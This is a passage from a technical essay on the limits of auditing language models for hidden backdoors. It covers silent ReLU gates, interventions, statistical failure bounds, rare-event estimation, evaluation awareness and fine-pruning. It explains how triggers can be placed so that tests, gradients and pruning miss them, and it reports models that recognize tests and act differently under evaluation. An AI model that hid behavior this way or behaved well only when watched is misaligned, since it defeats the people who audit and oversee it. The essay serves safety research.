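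The trigger still has to push u·x above b. In a transformer, the geometry makes this easy. Most models rescale x to a standard length before it enters the block, so all such vectors lie on a sphere, perhaps stretched by fixed factors. A flat cut can slice any one point off a sphere without touching a finite number of other points. The builder only has to choose u so that the cut removes the trigger's own vector. If a tested vector lies close to it, the slice is thin, and the neuron needs large outgoing weights to have much effect. (An auditor who overwrites the rescaled vector directly can leave the sphere, which makes the builder's job harder.)

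Because N′ must have the same shape as N, the builder also needs a spare neuron. Real networks often have some. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) ran over 20 million tokens of varied text through the OPT models, which use ReLU. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, the largest they tested, more than 70% of the neurons never activated. They could not tell whether these neurons are incapable of activating or respond to patterns too rare to have appeared in the text. If a neuron stays at zero throughout an audit, its outgoing weights are always multiplied by zero, so the builder can set them to anything.

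Newer models have idle neurons too. *Aurora* (Dewulf, Pai and colleagues, 2026) counts a neuron as dead if it has very low activity and receives almost no learning signal. By that standard, about 5,630 of the 524,288 MLP neurons in Rnj-1 are dead, as are about 28% of those in the first layer of Laguna-XS.2. Nearly the same neurons were dead on web text, mathematics and code, and the researchers infer that these neurons contribute little to anything. The overlap is good evidence against a specialty in, say, mathematics, but a neuron that activates only on one particular phrase would also be inactive on every dataset that lacks the phrase. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024) distinguishes neurons that are at zero on every sampled input from neurons that cannot turn back on, though researchers tend to call both "dead".

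### Four small gates

How much an intervention can reveal depends on what activates the silent pathway. In the following examples, each letter stands for a component that is 1 when some feature is present in the input and 0 otherwise. The gate is a neuron that produces the unwanted behavior whenever its value is above zero. Patches copy values only between test inputs.

| Gate | Test inputs | No intervention | One patch | Two patches | Zero ablation |
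|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(a + b − 1) | a and b never occur together | silent | fires | fires | silent |
| ReLU(a + b + c − 2) | a, b and c occur one at a time | silent | silent | fires | silent |
| ReLU(a + t − 1) | t never occurs | silent | silent | silent | silent |
| ReLU(0.5 − d) | d always occurs | silent | silent | silent | fires |

Suppose a gate computes ReLU(a + b − 1), and the test inputs give (a, b) the values (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the two features are never active together. The sums inside the ReLU are −1, 0 and 0, and the gate outputs zero each time. Someone who only watches these runs would see the same record from a network without the gate. But if the auditor copies a from the second run into the third, the sum becomes 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and the gate activates. Mean ablation also activates it, but more weakly: replacing a with its average of 1/3 in the third run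 gives 1/3 + 1 − 1 = 1/3.

Interventions are therefore stronger than observation, because they can combine values that no test input combines. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that this is usually possible. If a network's natural states are plotted as points, with one axis per component, swapping coordinates between them will eventually produce a point outside the shape they fill, unless that shape is a box with sides parallel to the axes. On a disk of radius r, for example, combining the horizontal position of the rightmost point with the vertical position of the topmost point gives a point r√2 from the center, which is outside the disk. In the gate's case, the test inputs supply three corners of a square, and the patch supplies the fourth.

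If three inputs each show one feature, (a, b, c) takes the values (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the sum inside ReLU(a + b + c − 2) is −1 on each. Copying either b from the second input or c from the third into the first raises the sum only to 0, so the gate stays closed. It opens if the auditor copies both in the same run. A gate of this kind on k features needs k − 1 simultaneous patches.

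Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, would classify this as an AND gate, which requires all of its inputs, rather than an OR gate, which requires only one. They prove that corrupting parts of a normal run finds every input of an AND gate but can miss inputs of an OR gate, because any remaining input keeps it active. They also prove that restoring parts of a corrupted run finds every input of an OR gate but can miss inputs of an AND gate, so they recommend using both procedures. However, both start from a prompt on which the behavior occurs. An auditor looking for a hidden behavior has no such prompt and can only turn on a gate's inputs from an inactive state, which, like restoration, can miss the inputs of an AND gate.

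In ReLU(a + t − 1), a is never more than 1 and the feature t is 0 on every test input. Replacing t with its value from a donor input, with its average, or with zero therefore leaves it at 0. The sum never rises above 0, so the ReLU outputs 0 whatever the auditor swaps and however many swaps happen at once.

Whether a real trigger resembles t or the three separate features depends partly on the test prompts. "Quartz" and "ledger" are ordinary words, so some prompts might contain one or the other. An auditor could then, in principle, assemble the internal signal for "Quartz ledger:" from pieces. The auditor would have no pieces to assemble if the trigger's parts never appeared in the tests.

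If a feature d equals 1 on every test input, the gate ReLU(0.5 − d) outputs 0 because its input is −0.5. Resample ablation and mean ablation both leave d at 1, so the gate stays closed. Zero ablation sets d to 0, which raises the gate's input to 0.5 and opens it.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found the same disagreement between methods in a real model. Yavuz intervened on 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B as it answered multiple-choice questions about capitals. Setting the neurons to zero cut the model's margin in favor of the right answer by 27%, but replacing their values with those from other questions had almost no effect. The neurons barely varied between questions, with a typical deviation of 0.12 against a typical magnitude of 2.53. The answer relied on a near-constant signal that zero ablation removed, so the result doesn't point to a hidden gate.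 Even when zero ablation does open a gate, the auditor still has to find out whether any input can turn d off, because if none can, the gate never affects what the model does.

### The number of combinations

Testing all pairs of patches would expose the three-feature gate, but the number of runs is a problem. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) points out that exact patching takes a separate run for every component on every prompt. A network with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs and 166,167,000 triples. Testing every triple on ten thousand prompts, with only one choice of donors each, would take about 1.66 trillion runs, or 53 years at a thousand runs per second.

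A network can also have far more than a thousand components. Rnj-1's MLP neurons alone form about 137 billion pairs. Yavuz could test every subset of a group of neurons because each group had only 12 members, and therefore 4,096 subsets. Chen and colleagues consider intervening repeatedly on combinations to find complete OR gates, but reject this as computationally intractable.

Ordinary computations are often easier to find than these numbers suggest. In another of Yavuz's experiments, the models answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". Patching in activations from a question whose answer was "Simba" made "Simba" the preferred answer. The smallest set of neurons that achieved this had 4 members in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 in Gemma-3-1B and 8 in Llama-3.2-1B. An auditor who patched up to three neurons at a time and looked only at the final answer would have seen no change in any of the three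 models. But the margin between the answers shrank gradually as Yavuz added neurons, so even small patches had a measurable effect, whereas a gate with a threshold shows no effect until all its inputs are present.

Instead of searching systematically, an auditor can mix activations at random. In the three-feature example, drawing each component's value from a randomly chosen test input switches on all three features once in 27 runs on average. If each feature occurs in one prompt in a hundred, the chance falls to one in a million per run, which may still take less compute than testing every triple. If one of the features never occurs in the tests, the chance is zero. Random mixing also disturbs everything else in the network. The auditor would have to monitor the silent neurons directly, because the output would be garbled, and then work out whether a real input could also activate them.

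### What gradients add

Attribution patching estimates the effects of patches with less compute. It calculates the gradient, which measures how steeply the output rises or falls with each component's activation, and multiplies each slope by the size of the proposed change. One backward pass yields estimates for all single patches at once. Zhang and colleagues stress that these estimates can be far from the true effects.

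Gradients contain information that the proof left out. A gradient depends on how the network behaves at states right next to the visited one, so two networks can agree at a state but have different gradients there. To fool an auditor who uses gradients, N′ has to agree with N throughout a small neighborhood of every visited state.

A ReLU gate meets this stricter condition automatically if its sum is below zero. If the sum is −1, for example, a small change to any input leaves the gate's output at zero, so all the slopes through the gate are zero, as are the slopes with respect to its own weights.

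At the threshold, the gradient depends on a programming convention. When a is 1 and b is 0, the sum in ReLU(a + b − 1) is exactly 0. Raising b by 0.1 opens the gate and lowering it does nothing, so there is no single correct slope. The standard software libraries, PyTorch and TensorFlow, use zero, according to *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (2021). The computed gradient is therefore zero, even though a small increase in b would open the gate.

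Some methods add up gradients at several points between two inputs. The usual path is a straight line, but *EAP-GP* (2025) notes that it can get stuck in regions where gradients are nearly zero. In the two-feature gate, for example, a + b is always 1 on the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so the gate stays shut the whole way. *EAP-GP* proposes bending the path according to the model's gradients, but a gate with zero gradient gives no direction in which to bend it. Flat regions also cause errors in ordinary circuits. *AtP* (2024) reports many components whose real effects the gradient missed, especially in attention heads whose attention pattern was saturated.

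Many current models use smooth alternatives to ReLU, which never shut off completely. With SiLU, a common choice, a sum of −5 gives a value of about −0.03 and a slope of similar size, which an auditor could detect and follow. At a sum of −20, both are about −0.00000004. When Yavuz repeated some interventions with a different batch size, using the 16-bit arithmetic common for large models, the largest shift in the results was between 0.125 and 0.5 logits, depending on the model. Variation of that size would hide the effect of a sum of −20 unless the outgoing weights were enormous.

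### Reading the weights

The bank's auditor has the model's full weights, which differ between N and N′. If the auditor reads them, the evidence no longer depends only on visited states, so the argument's first premise is false.

Grant and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand, in which one neuron in a circuit computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄). The natural inputs are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The sums are 0, 0, −1 and −2, so the neuron never activates on them. They activate it by adding the class A mean minus the class B mean to the first class B input. An auditor can see from the weights, without intervening, that (1, 1, 0, 0) would give a sum of 2.

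An auditor can recover some weights without looking at them by recording each neuron's sum before ReLU. For the two-feature gate, the sums were −1, 0 and 0. The only linear formula in a and b that fits all three is a + b − 1, so the auditor could use these records to distinguish a network with the gate from one without it. This method fails for ReLU(a + t − 1) because t is always 0 in the tests, so the sums are the same whatever the weight on t is. In general, recorded sums determine a neuron's weights only along directions in which the test states vary.

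Even if we know that (1, 1, 0, 0) would fire a neuron, we may not know whether any input to the full network produces those values at that point. In a model with billions of weights, this can be very hard to determine, even with access to all the weights.

### Restricting the possible networks

The argument also fails if the auditor knows enough about the network in advance to rule out every N′. Suppose the auditor knows that a model's output is a weighted sum of 100 inputs plus a constant. Then 101 suitably varied test inputs determine the weights and the constant, and no other network of this form fits the record. The certificate would have to list that knowledge as an assumption.

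Computer scientists have studied a less restrictive case, in which a tester tries to identify an unknown machine and knows only a limit on its number of internal states. Yannakakis shows why this is hard with a machine built like a combination lock. If the lock opens only after the right sequence of k inputs, and each input has m possible values, the tester may have to try all mᵏ sequences, which is about 6 × 10¹⁸ for Khilar's four-token trigger. The limit on states makes a certificate possible in principle, but it can require too many tests to be practical.

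No one has established that neural networks trained on text satisfy such a restriction. Even in very small networks, several explanations can pass the same interventional tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) enumerated candidate explanations of small networks and found several circuits that reproduced a network's behavior without error. It also found several algorithms that perfectly matched the network's internal computations under interchange interventions.

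### When the difference matters

N and N′ differ in some state that the audit did not visit. This difference is a hidden behavior only if a real input reaches that state and the resulting output violates the specification. If no input reaches it, the two networks behave identically and the certificate is true of both. An auditor can remove the problem by testing every possible input. This is practical for a network with 20 yes-or-no inputs, which has 1,048,576 possible combinations, but it is not feasible for a language model.

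Conditional behavior is not hard to train into a network, which weakens the objection that N′ is a mathematical contrivance that nobody would build and training would never produce. Santos-Grueiro used ordinary supervised fine-tuning to make Llama-3.2-3B comply perfectly when prompts openly signaled an evaluation and behave differently when they only implied the same intention. This result does not show that such behavior is common.

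The objection has some force, because the argument shows only that N′ is possible. An auditor who knows where a model came from and how it was trained may reasonably think N′ very unlikely. But that judgment comes from outside the record, so the auditor would have to state it as an assumption.

The argument also does not establish how often the bank's customers would encounter the behavior. If one in ten of their prompts triggered it, a random sample of ten thousand prompts from the same source would almost certainly have included some that triggered it.

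## What a clean sample of inputs can bound

If the bank's auditor draws the test prompts at random, a clean result limits how often the model can misbehave on prompts from the same source. Let p be the failure rate, meaning the probability that a random prompt from that source leads to an output that violates the specification. One draw comes out clean with probability 1 − p, so n independent draws all come out clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean sample, the auditor sets this probability to 5% and solves for p:

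p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

For ten thousand prompts, the bound is 3 failures in 10,000. Fewer than one in twenty models with a higher failure rate would pass. At 99% confidence the bound rises to 4.6 in 10,000, so the auditor could still sign a stronger certificate than the one in the earlier example, which allowed one violation in a thousand. The prompts do have to be new to the developer. If the developer had already run them and trained away the failures, a clean result would be much weaker evidence.

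A system that fails at a rate of 0.0003 gives 300,000 bad answers in a billion requests. To bound the expected number below one, the auditor would need about three billion clean draws. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

A good trigger adds almost nothing to p. If an auditor drew nine tokens, the length of Gaperon-8B's Latin trigger, at random from a vocabulary of 128,000, the chance of hitting one fixed sequence would be 1 in 128,000⁹, or about 1 in 10⁴⁶. Ten thousand draws raise the chance to about 1 in 10⁴². Counting all six orders of the three Latin words as hits raises it by less than a factor of ten. Real prompts aren't random strings, but an attacker would avoid phrases common in them. The certificate for 0.0003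 would still be true of the backdoored model, because the model does fail that rarely on prompts like the auditor's.

### A million interventions on the same prompts

The n in the formula is the number of independently drawn prompts. If an auditor performs 100 interventions on each of 10,000 such prompts, n is 10,000 and the bound is 0.0003. Counting all million results as n would wrongly give a bound of 0.000003.

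Suppose a trigger occurs in one prompt in 20,000, and an auditor runs each of 10,000 random prompts 100 times. The chance that none of the prompts contains the trigger is about 61%, and running each prompt more than once doesn't reduce it. If the auditor instead used a million separate random prompts, the chance that none contained the trigger would be about 2 in 10²².

Interventions are still useful because patching can combine internal values that no test prompt combines. But patched runs are not sampled from customers' prompts, so they cannot show how often those prompts will meet a condition.

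Near-duplicate prompts inflate n in the same way. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted in Willison (2025), describes a test suite for extreme behavior such as blackmail. The suite consisted of many similar variants of three core scenarios. If a model treats all variants of a scenario alike, n is 3, and a clean result shows only that the failure rate is below 63%.

### From test prompts to customers' prompts

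The bank cares about the prompts its customers will write, which may differ from the auditor's. Let P(x) be the probability of input x in testing and Q(x) its probability in use. Suppose that no input is more than K times as likely in use as in testing, so that Q(x) ≤ K·P(x) for every x. Adding up both sides over the set F of all inputs on which the model fails gives

Q(F) ≤ K·P(F) ≤ 3K/n

The failure rate in use is therefore at most K times the test bound. With ten thousand clean prompts and K = 10, the bank's bound is 0.003. At K = 3,334 the bound exceeds 1, so it is uninformative. These assumptions don't support a tighter bound, because all the failures might lie on inputs where the ratio is exactly K.

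K is a worst case over all inputs, including ones nobody has seen, so the auditor can't estimate it by comparing samples. Instead, the auditor has to justify a value for K from how the prompts were collected. If the prompts are a random sample of the bank's own traffic and that traffic never changes, K is 1. Jones and colleagues note that data from a beta test helps with differences between testing and use, but not with changes over time.

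If use contains an input that testing cannot produce, P(x) is zero and no finite K works. The auditor can then only bound the failure rate by 3K/n plus the share of such inputs in use. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. No log from 2026 contains a real prompt from 2032. An auditor who anticipated this trigger could write imitations, but without them the share of use outside the test distribution would be 100% from the start of 2032.

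An attacker who knows the trigger can also make K very large. If the attacker sends the Latin phrase in one request in a million, and testing produces it with probability 10⁻⁴⁶, K is 10⁴⁰.

### Probabilities too small to sample

Several research groups have tried to estimate failure rates far below 3/n without billions of test runs. One way is to get more information from each prompt. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a prompt that usually gets a safe answer might get a dangerous one once in a thousand tries. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a prompt produces a given behavior its elicitation probability, and they found that the highest elicitation probabilities in a sample of prompts grow predictably with sample size.

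They convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the number of queries. They then extend the line to forecast the risk for a larger number of queries. With 900 queries, they forecast the risk at 90,000 to within a factor of ten in 86% of the tests on misuse, such as requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) also estimates the risk of each query and uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to forecast the risk on unseen queries. Its forecasts were reliable on 7,725 queries, 25 paraphrases of each of 309 questions.

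These forecasts assume that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and that risk rises smoothly from the mildest prompts to the worst. If a model has a sharp trigger, prompts without the trigger may all have elicitation probabilities near zero, and a line fitted to the ten highest would not predict the one prompt that elicits the behavior nearly every time.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested a more direct approach, which is to estimate how likely a model is to produce a given rare output. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and eight input distributions, such as random English words or random fragments of Python code, in which each token is drawn independently. For each distribution, they chose up to 256 tokens that the model outputs with a probability between one in a billion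 and one in 100,000. They determined the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion runs, then allowed each estimation method about 65,000 runs.

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution in which the failure is more common, then corrects for the change. Suppose a model fails whenever a certain word appears, and the word appears in one test prompt in a million. The auditor draws 10,000 prompts from a source in which one in ten contains the word, and sees about 1,000 failures. Each failure gets a weight of 0.000001/0.1 = 0.00001, the ratio of the word's two frequencies. The weights add up to about 0.01, and dividing by 10,000 gives the true failure rate of about one in a million.

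The auditor has to know which word to make more common. Wu and Hilton use the model's gradients to guide the search. One method makes individual tokens more likely if they raise the target's score, and the other takes a random walk that changes one token at a time. A gate that is firmly shut has zero gradient, so its gradient can't guide this kind of search.

The other approach extrapolates from activations and doesn't need to find a failing input. The most successful version splits the model's last activation vector into two parts and treats them as independent. It combines the first part from each run with the second part from every other run, which turns 65,000 real vectors into over four billion synthetic ones. The estimate is the fraction of these that would produce the target token.

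The table shows the average losses, where zero is perfect. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Extrapolation from activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, boosted tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

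All three methods beat the constant guess, which stands in for ordinary sampling. But even the best average losses are about what an auditor would get by always estimating ten times too high. The losses also understate the error an auditor would see, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's outputs using the true probabilities, which an auditor wouldn't have.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) drops this adjustment and uses a loss function that can handle estimates of zero. This matters because importance sampling often finds no failing input for the rarest events and returns zero, which an auditor could easily mistake for a reassuring result. Extrapolation avoids zeros but tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest events.

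They also propose a new method that starts with many typical activation vectors, keeps those closest to producing the target token, spreads them out with small random moves, and repeats. If it keeps half each round and the target appears after 20 rounds, the estimate is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with extrapolation on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, extrapolation did best because it tends to overestimate, an error that an auditor looking for backdoors would probably prefer.

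The random moves follow a curve fitted to activations from ordinary inputs, so the estimates can be wrong if the curve assigns too little probability to the activations a trigger produces. The method can also reach activations that no text produces. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence rather than certified bounds. They tested the same small models as Wu and Hilton, and nobody knows whether the results hold for large ones.

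All of these methods estimate the probability of a specified bad output under a specified distribution of inputs. The output can be fairly broad: Wu and Hilton suggest defining "writes buggy code" by using a second model to check whether the code has bugs. But someone still has to write that specification beforehand.

Wu and Hilton suggest drawing inputs from a distribution wide enough to give some probability to anything that could occur in use. This makes K finite, but it can still be enormous. If the inputs are nine tokens long and all sequences are equally likely, K is at most about 10⁴⁶, because no input can have a probability above 1 in use. To rule out a single bad sequence, the auditor would then have to show that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁴⁶. The rarest events in these experiments had probabilities around 10⁻⁹. They add that failure would have to be defined very strictly, since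 a model given such varied inputs might otherwise meet the definition by accident.

Finding a failing input may be infeasible even when the probability of failure is easy to estimate. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a code made by scrambling its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular code, but because the codes behave like random numbers, anyone can calculate how often each should appear. This is one reason the Alignment Research Center, where both worked, wants to estimate a network's behavior from its structure. Its post *Competing with sampling* describes the goal as an algorithm that takes as input an explanation of the network, even one as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. Parulekar and Liu report that Wilson Wu and colleagues (2026) have beaten sampling in this way on wide networks with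 random weights, which are much easier to analyze than trained ones.

### When the test itself is the condition

A model might behave well only when it detects a test. If every test prompt contains a cue that some real prompts lack, K is infinite.

Santos-Grueiro simulated this with two agents that have to cross a ten-by-ten grid without stepping in lava. In the 1,000 test layouts, blue guardrails always line the bridge. In deployment, only half the layouts have them. One agent always avoids the lava, while the other takes a risky shortcut if it sees few guardrails. Each agent ran 100,000 episodes in each setting.

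| Agent | Failures in testing | Failures in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Careful only with guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

The second agent failed 8 times in testing, one fewer than the first. A statistician could have certified with 95% confidence that the second agent's failure rate was below about 0.015%, and that bound would have held for layouts with guardrails. But half the deployment layouts had no guardrails, so the agent must have failed on nearly all of those.

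Santos-Grueiro programmed both agents by hand, so the simulation illustrates the problem but doesn't show that training produces such agents. An auditor who knew the cue would have needed only one layout without guardrails to expose the second agent about 97% of the time.

The theorem behind the simulation assumes that the evaluator sees only a finite set of interactions, that some possible models can behave differently depending on a signal that correlates with testing, and that two possible models behave identically in every interaction the evaluator can see but differently elsewhere. Much as in the argument about visited states, no test of behavior in that setting can tell these two models apart, because every step of every visible interaction has the same probability under both.

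The theorem is correct, but its last assumption is close to its conclusion. The assumption is that the two models agree for every signal value that can occur in a test. If one test in a hundred lacked the cue, and the bad model always misbehaved without it, ten thousand tests would include about a hundred failures. The theorem therefore applies only to tests that are perfectly recognizable, or to models that misbehave only at signal values that never occur in a test. It also doesn't estimate how common such models are.

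As evidence that real models can meet the second assumption, Santos-Grueiro cites the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, which needed only about 1,500 training examples. The model only had to output one of two labels, depending on whether the system prompt announced an evaluation or deployment. When the announcements were paraphrased, it gave the right label on only 15.9% of 2,880 prompts, and two thirds of its outputs contained neither label. It had apparently learned to react to particular sentences, much as Khilar's models react to "Quartz ledger:". The fine-tuning result is therefore weak evidence that a small model can learn so easily to recognize tests in general.

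Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how much behavior can change between testing and use:

V ≤ √(2I)

V is the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any set of actions, and I is the amount of information, in nats, that the model's observations carry about which setting it is in. The answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question carries 0.69 nats. If the observations carry no information, the model must behave the same way in both settings. But for V to be at most 0.0003, the same size as the bound from ten thousand clean prompts, the value of I can't exceed 0.000000045 nats. A test suite would probably have to consist of real traffic to be that close to it.

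More tests of a kind the model can already recognize don't help, as Santos-Grueiro argues in a companion paper, *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026). They add examples of how the model behaves in tests, but they don't remove the cue it uses to recognize them.

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves that behavior alone cannot show that a model is unable to recognize tests. A model that can't distinguish two inputs has to answer them alike, and an evaluator who can distinguish them will notice. But a model that can distinguish them can also answer them alike. Tests can therefore prove that a model distinguishes two inputs, but proving that it doesn't requires assuming that the model is cooperating.

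### What developers report about test recognition

System cards, the reports developers publish with new models, describe models that often recognize tests. In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of the suite with three core scenarios because Claude Haiku 4.5 showed many clear signs of recognizing all three. The later system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentions being in a test significantly more often than its predecessors did, and that its internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic has so far found only modest effects of this recognition on behavior.

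OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons in its written chain of thought about how it will be graded or rewarded. Six days after publication, OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should interpret that absence alongside the findings on test recognition. According to Forkast, the evaluation organization Apollo Research found signs of test recognition in 41.1% of the model's samples at high reasoning effort.

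These figures come largely from what models write while reasoning, so they are a lower bound. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked after an interaction whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. However, the rate of unprompted remarks about being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Those remarks alone would have suggested that recognition was declining.

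Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to add § to its answer whenever it takes a prompt for a test, without mentioning tests in its reasoning. They then tried three families of methods for detecting this unstated recognition from the model's activations. None consistently beat chance, even though the model relied on fairly obvious cues.

The model itself also misjudged many prompts. When its system prompt identified it as the kind of model that uses the symbol, it marked 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but only 5.0% of prompts from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. It also marked 14.8% of prompts from real users. If a model that recognized tests this unevenly behaved well only when it detected one, it would misbehave in many safety tests. An auditor who can't change the model's internal representation of being tested should therefore include prompts from real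 users, which differ least from what the model will see in use.

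## Removing or stimulating components that stay silent

An auditor learns nothing about what a silent neuron does by ablating it, but can still delete it as a precaution. If a neuron outputs zero on all ten thousand test prompts, permanently fixing it at zero leaves the model's answers to those prompts unchanged and disables a gate such as ReLU(a + t − 1), whatever feature t stands for. The auditor can also force the neuron to activate and see what happens. Security researchers developed both ideas on small classifiers in 2018 and 2019, and researchers now use methods related to forced activation on language models.

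### Deleting what clean inputs don't use

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) tested deletion on three networks with known backdoors. A face-recognition network identified anyone in a particular pair of sunglasses as one chosen person. A speech network classified each spoken digit as the next one up when a certain noise pattern accompanied it. A traffic-sign network misread any sign with a Post-it note on it. In the face and speech networks, the triggers activated neurons that were almost inactive on inputs without the trigger, as earlier research had found for similar triggers.

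Their pruning defense has three steps:

1. Run the network on clean inputs and record each neuron's average activation.
2. Remove the neuron with the lowest average and measure accuracy on clean inputs again.
3. Keep removing neurons from the bottom of the ranking until accuracy has dropped by more than 4%.

The procedure pruned neurons only in the last of the convolutional layers, which scan the input for patterns. Pruning went through roughly three phases. It first removed neurons that responded to neither clean inputs nor the trigger, which changed nothing. It then removed neurons that responded only to the trigger, which disabled the backdoor without much loss of accuracy. Finally, it reached neurons the network needed for clean inputs, accuracy fell, and pruning stopped.

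The first phase was long, with the backdoors still working until 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been removed. A defender can't observe the second phase, because only the trigger would reveal it. The drop in accuracy is therefore an indirect sign that the second phase is over, and it is reliable only if the phases come in that order.

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg also tried fine-tuning, a short period of further training on clean inputs. Fine-tuning alone often leaves a backdoor in place, because training does not adjust the weights of a neuron that never activates. Fine-pruning prunes the network first and then fine-tunes it. The table gives each backdoor's success rate after each defense. For traffic signs, where any wrong answer counted as a success, it gives the relative loss of accuracy.

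| Network | No defense | Pruning | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech recognition | 77% | 13% | 44% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 35% | 92% | 29% |

Fine-pruning never reduced accuracy on clean inputs by more than 0.2 percentage points, and the defender didn't have to find the trigger. But the procedure runs the same way on a network with no backdoor, so it gives the bank no evidence about the original model, and the auditor could at most certify the pruned one. Pruning may also remove useful neurons, since some of the idle ones that Voita and colleagues found in the OPT models might respond to rare but legitimate text. A test set without such text would not show the loss.

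### When triggers and ordinary inputs share neurons

Pruning assumes that the hidden behavior depends on neurons that are less active on clean inputs than the neurons that ordinary behavior needs. The neuron h = ReLU(a + 10t) violates this assumption if a varies between 0 and 1 and the trigger feature t is 0 on every clean input. It is active throughout the tests, so it ranks among the useful neurons. When t is 1, its output rises to at least 10 and may outweigh the rest of the layer. A trigger can also work by suppression, as in ReLU(a − 10t), whose output drops to 0 only when the trigger is present.

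Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg mention both possibilities and built an attack to exploit the weakness. The attacker trains a clean network, removes its idle neurons, and trains the backdoor into the neurons that remain. The attacker then puts the idle neurons back, with their thresholds set so that they stay idle. A defender who prunes the least active neurons first removes these decoys before the other neurons. In the face network, accuracy fell below 23% before the backdoor began to fail. In the speech network, reducing the backdoor's success rate to 13% now lowered accuracy by 55% instead of 4%.

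Fine-tuning works better than pruning against this attack, because clean inputs activate the shared neurons, which lets training change them. Fine-pruning, which combines the two, reduced the new backdoors' success rate to zero in the face and speech networks and to 37% in the traffic-sign network. This suggests that an attacker would struggle to evade both methods, since pruning removes a backdoor in separate neurons and fine-tuning overwrites one in shared neurons.

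An experiment on a different kind of network soon undermined that argument. In *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems* (2019), Bachl, Hartl and colleagues trained a network to distinguish attacks from harmless internet traffic. Every packet carries a counter called the time-to-live (TTL), which normally starts at the same value for all packets in a connection. Their backdoor made the network classify an attack as harmless if the counter in the first packet was off by one. They did nothing to make the backdoor share neurons with normal behavior.

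The researchers tried pruning all layers, only the last layer, and only the first, and they also tried ranking neurons by how often they activated instead of how strongly. None of this removed the backdoor. If separate neurons had handled the trigger, each neuron's activation would have correlated with the trigger either almost perfectly or not at all. Many correlations were in between, so the researchers infer that most neurons handled both the trigger and ordinary inputs. Fine-tuning didn't help either, since it took more computation than training a new network. The only combination with a visible effect was pruning part of the first layer and then fine-tuning, which they attribute to the simplicity of their trigger.

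The same researchers had more success with random forests, collections of decision trees. An input to a decision tree follows yes-or-no questions down to a single leaf, so clean data either uses a leaf or doesn't. On one dataset, removing the least-used leaves brought the backdoor's success close to zero, and accuracy was still well above 99% with 90% of the leaves gone. On a second dataset, the backdoor kept working about 30% of the time. A varying counter occurs naturally in 7 of over 2 million connections in the first dataset and in 965 of over 2.3 million in the second. Even this rare natural use was apparently enough to keep some of the leaves that the backdoor needed from being removed.

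Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, studied backdoors in "teacher" models, which other developers download and adapt. The attacker trains the network so that the trigger produces the same features in a middle layer as clean photos of the target person. They did not measure which neurons the trigger used, but it probably relies on many of the same ones as ordinary photos, because it imitates their features. When they fine-pruned a face-recognition model with such a backdoor, the backdoor weakened only after they had removed a quarter of the neurons. By the end, accuracy had fallen below 11.5%.

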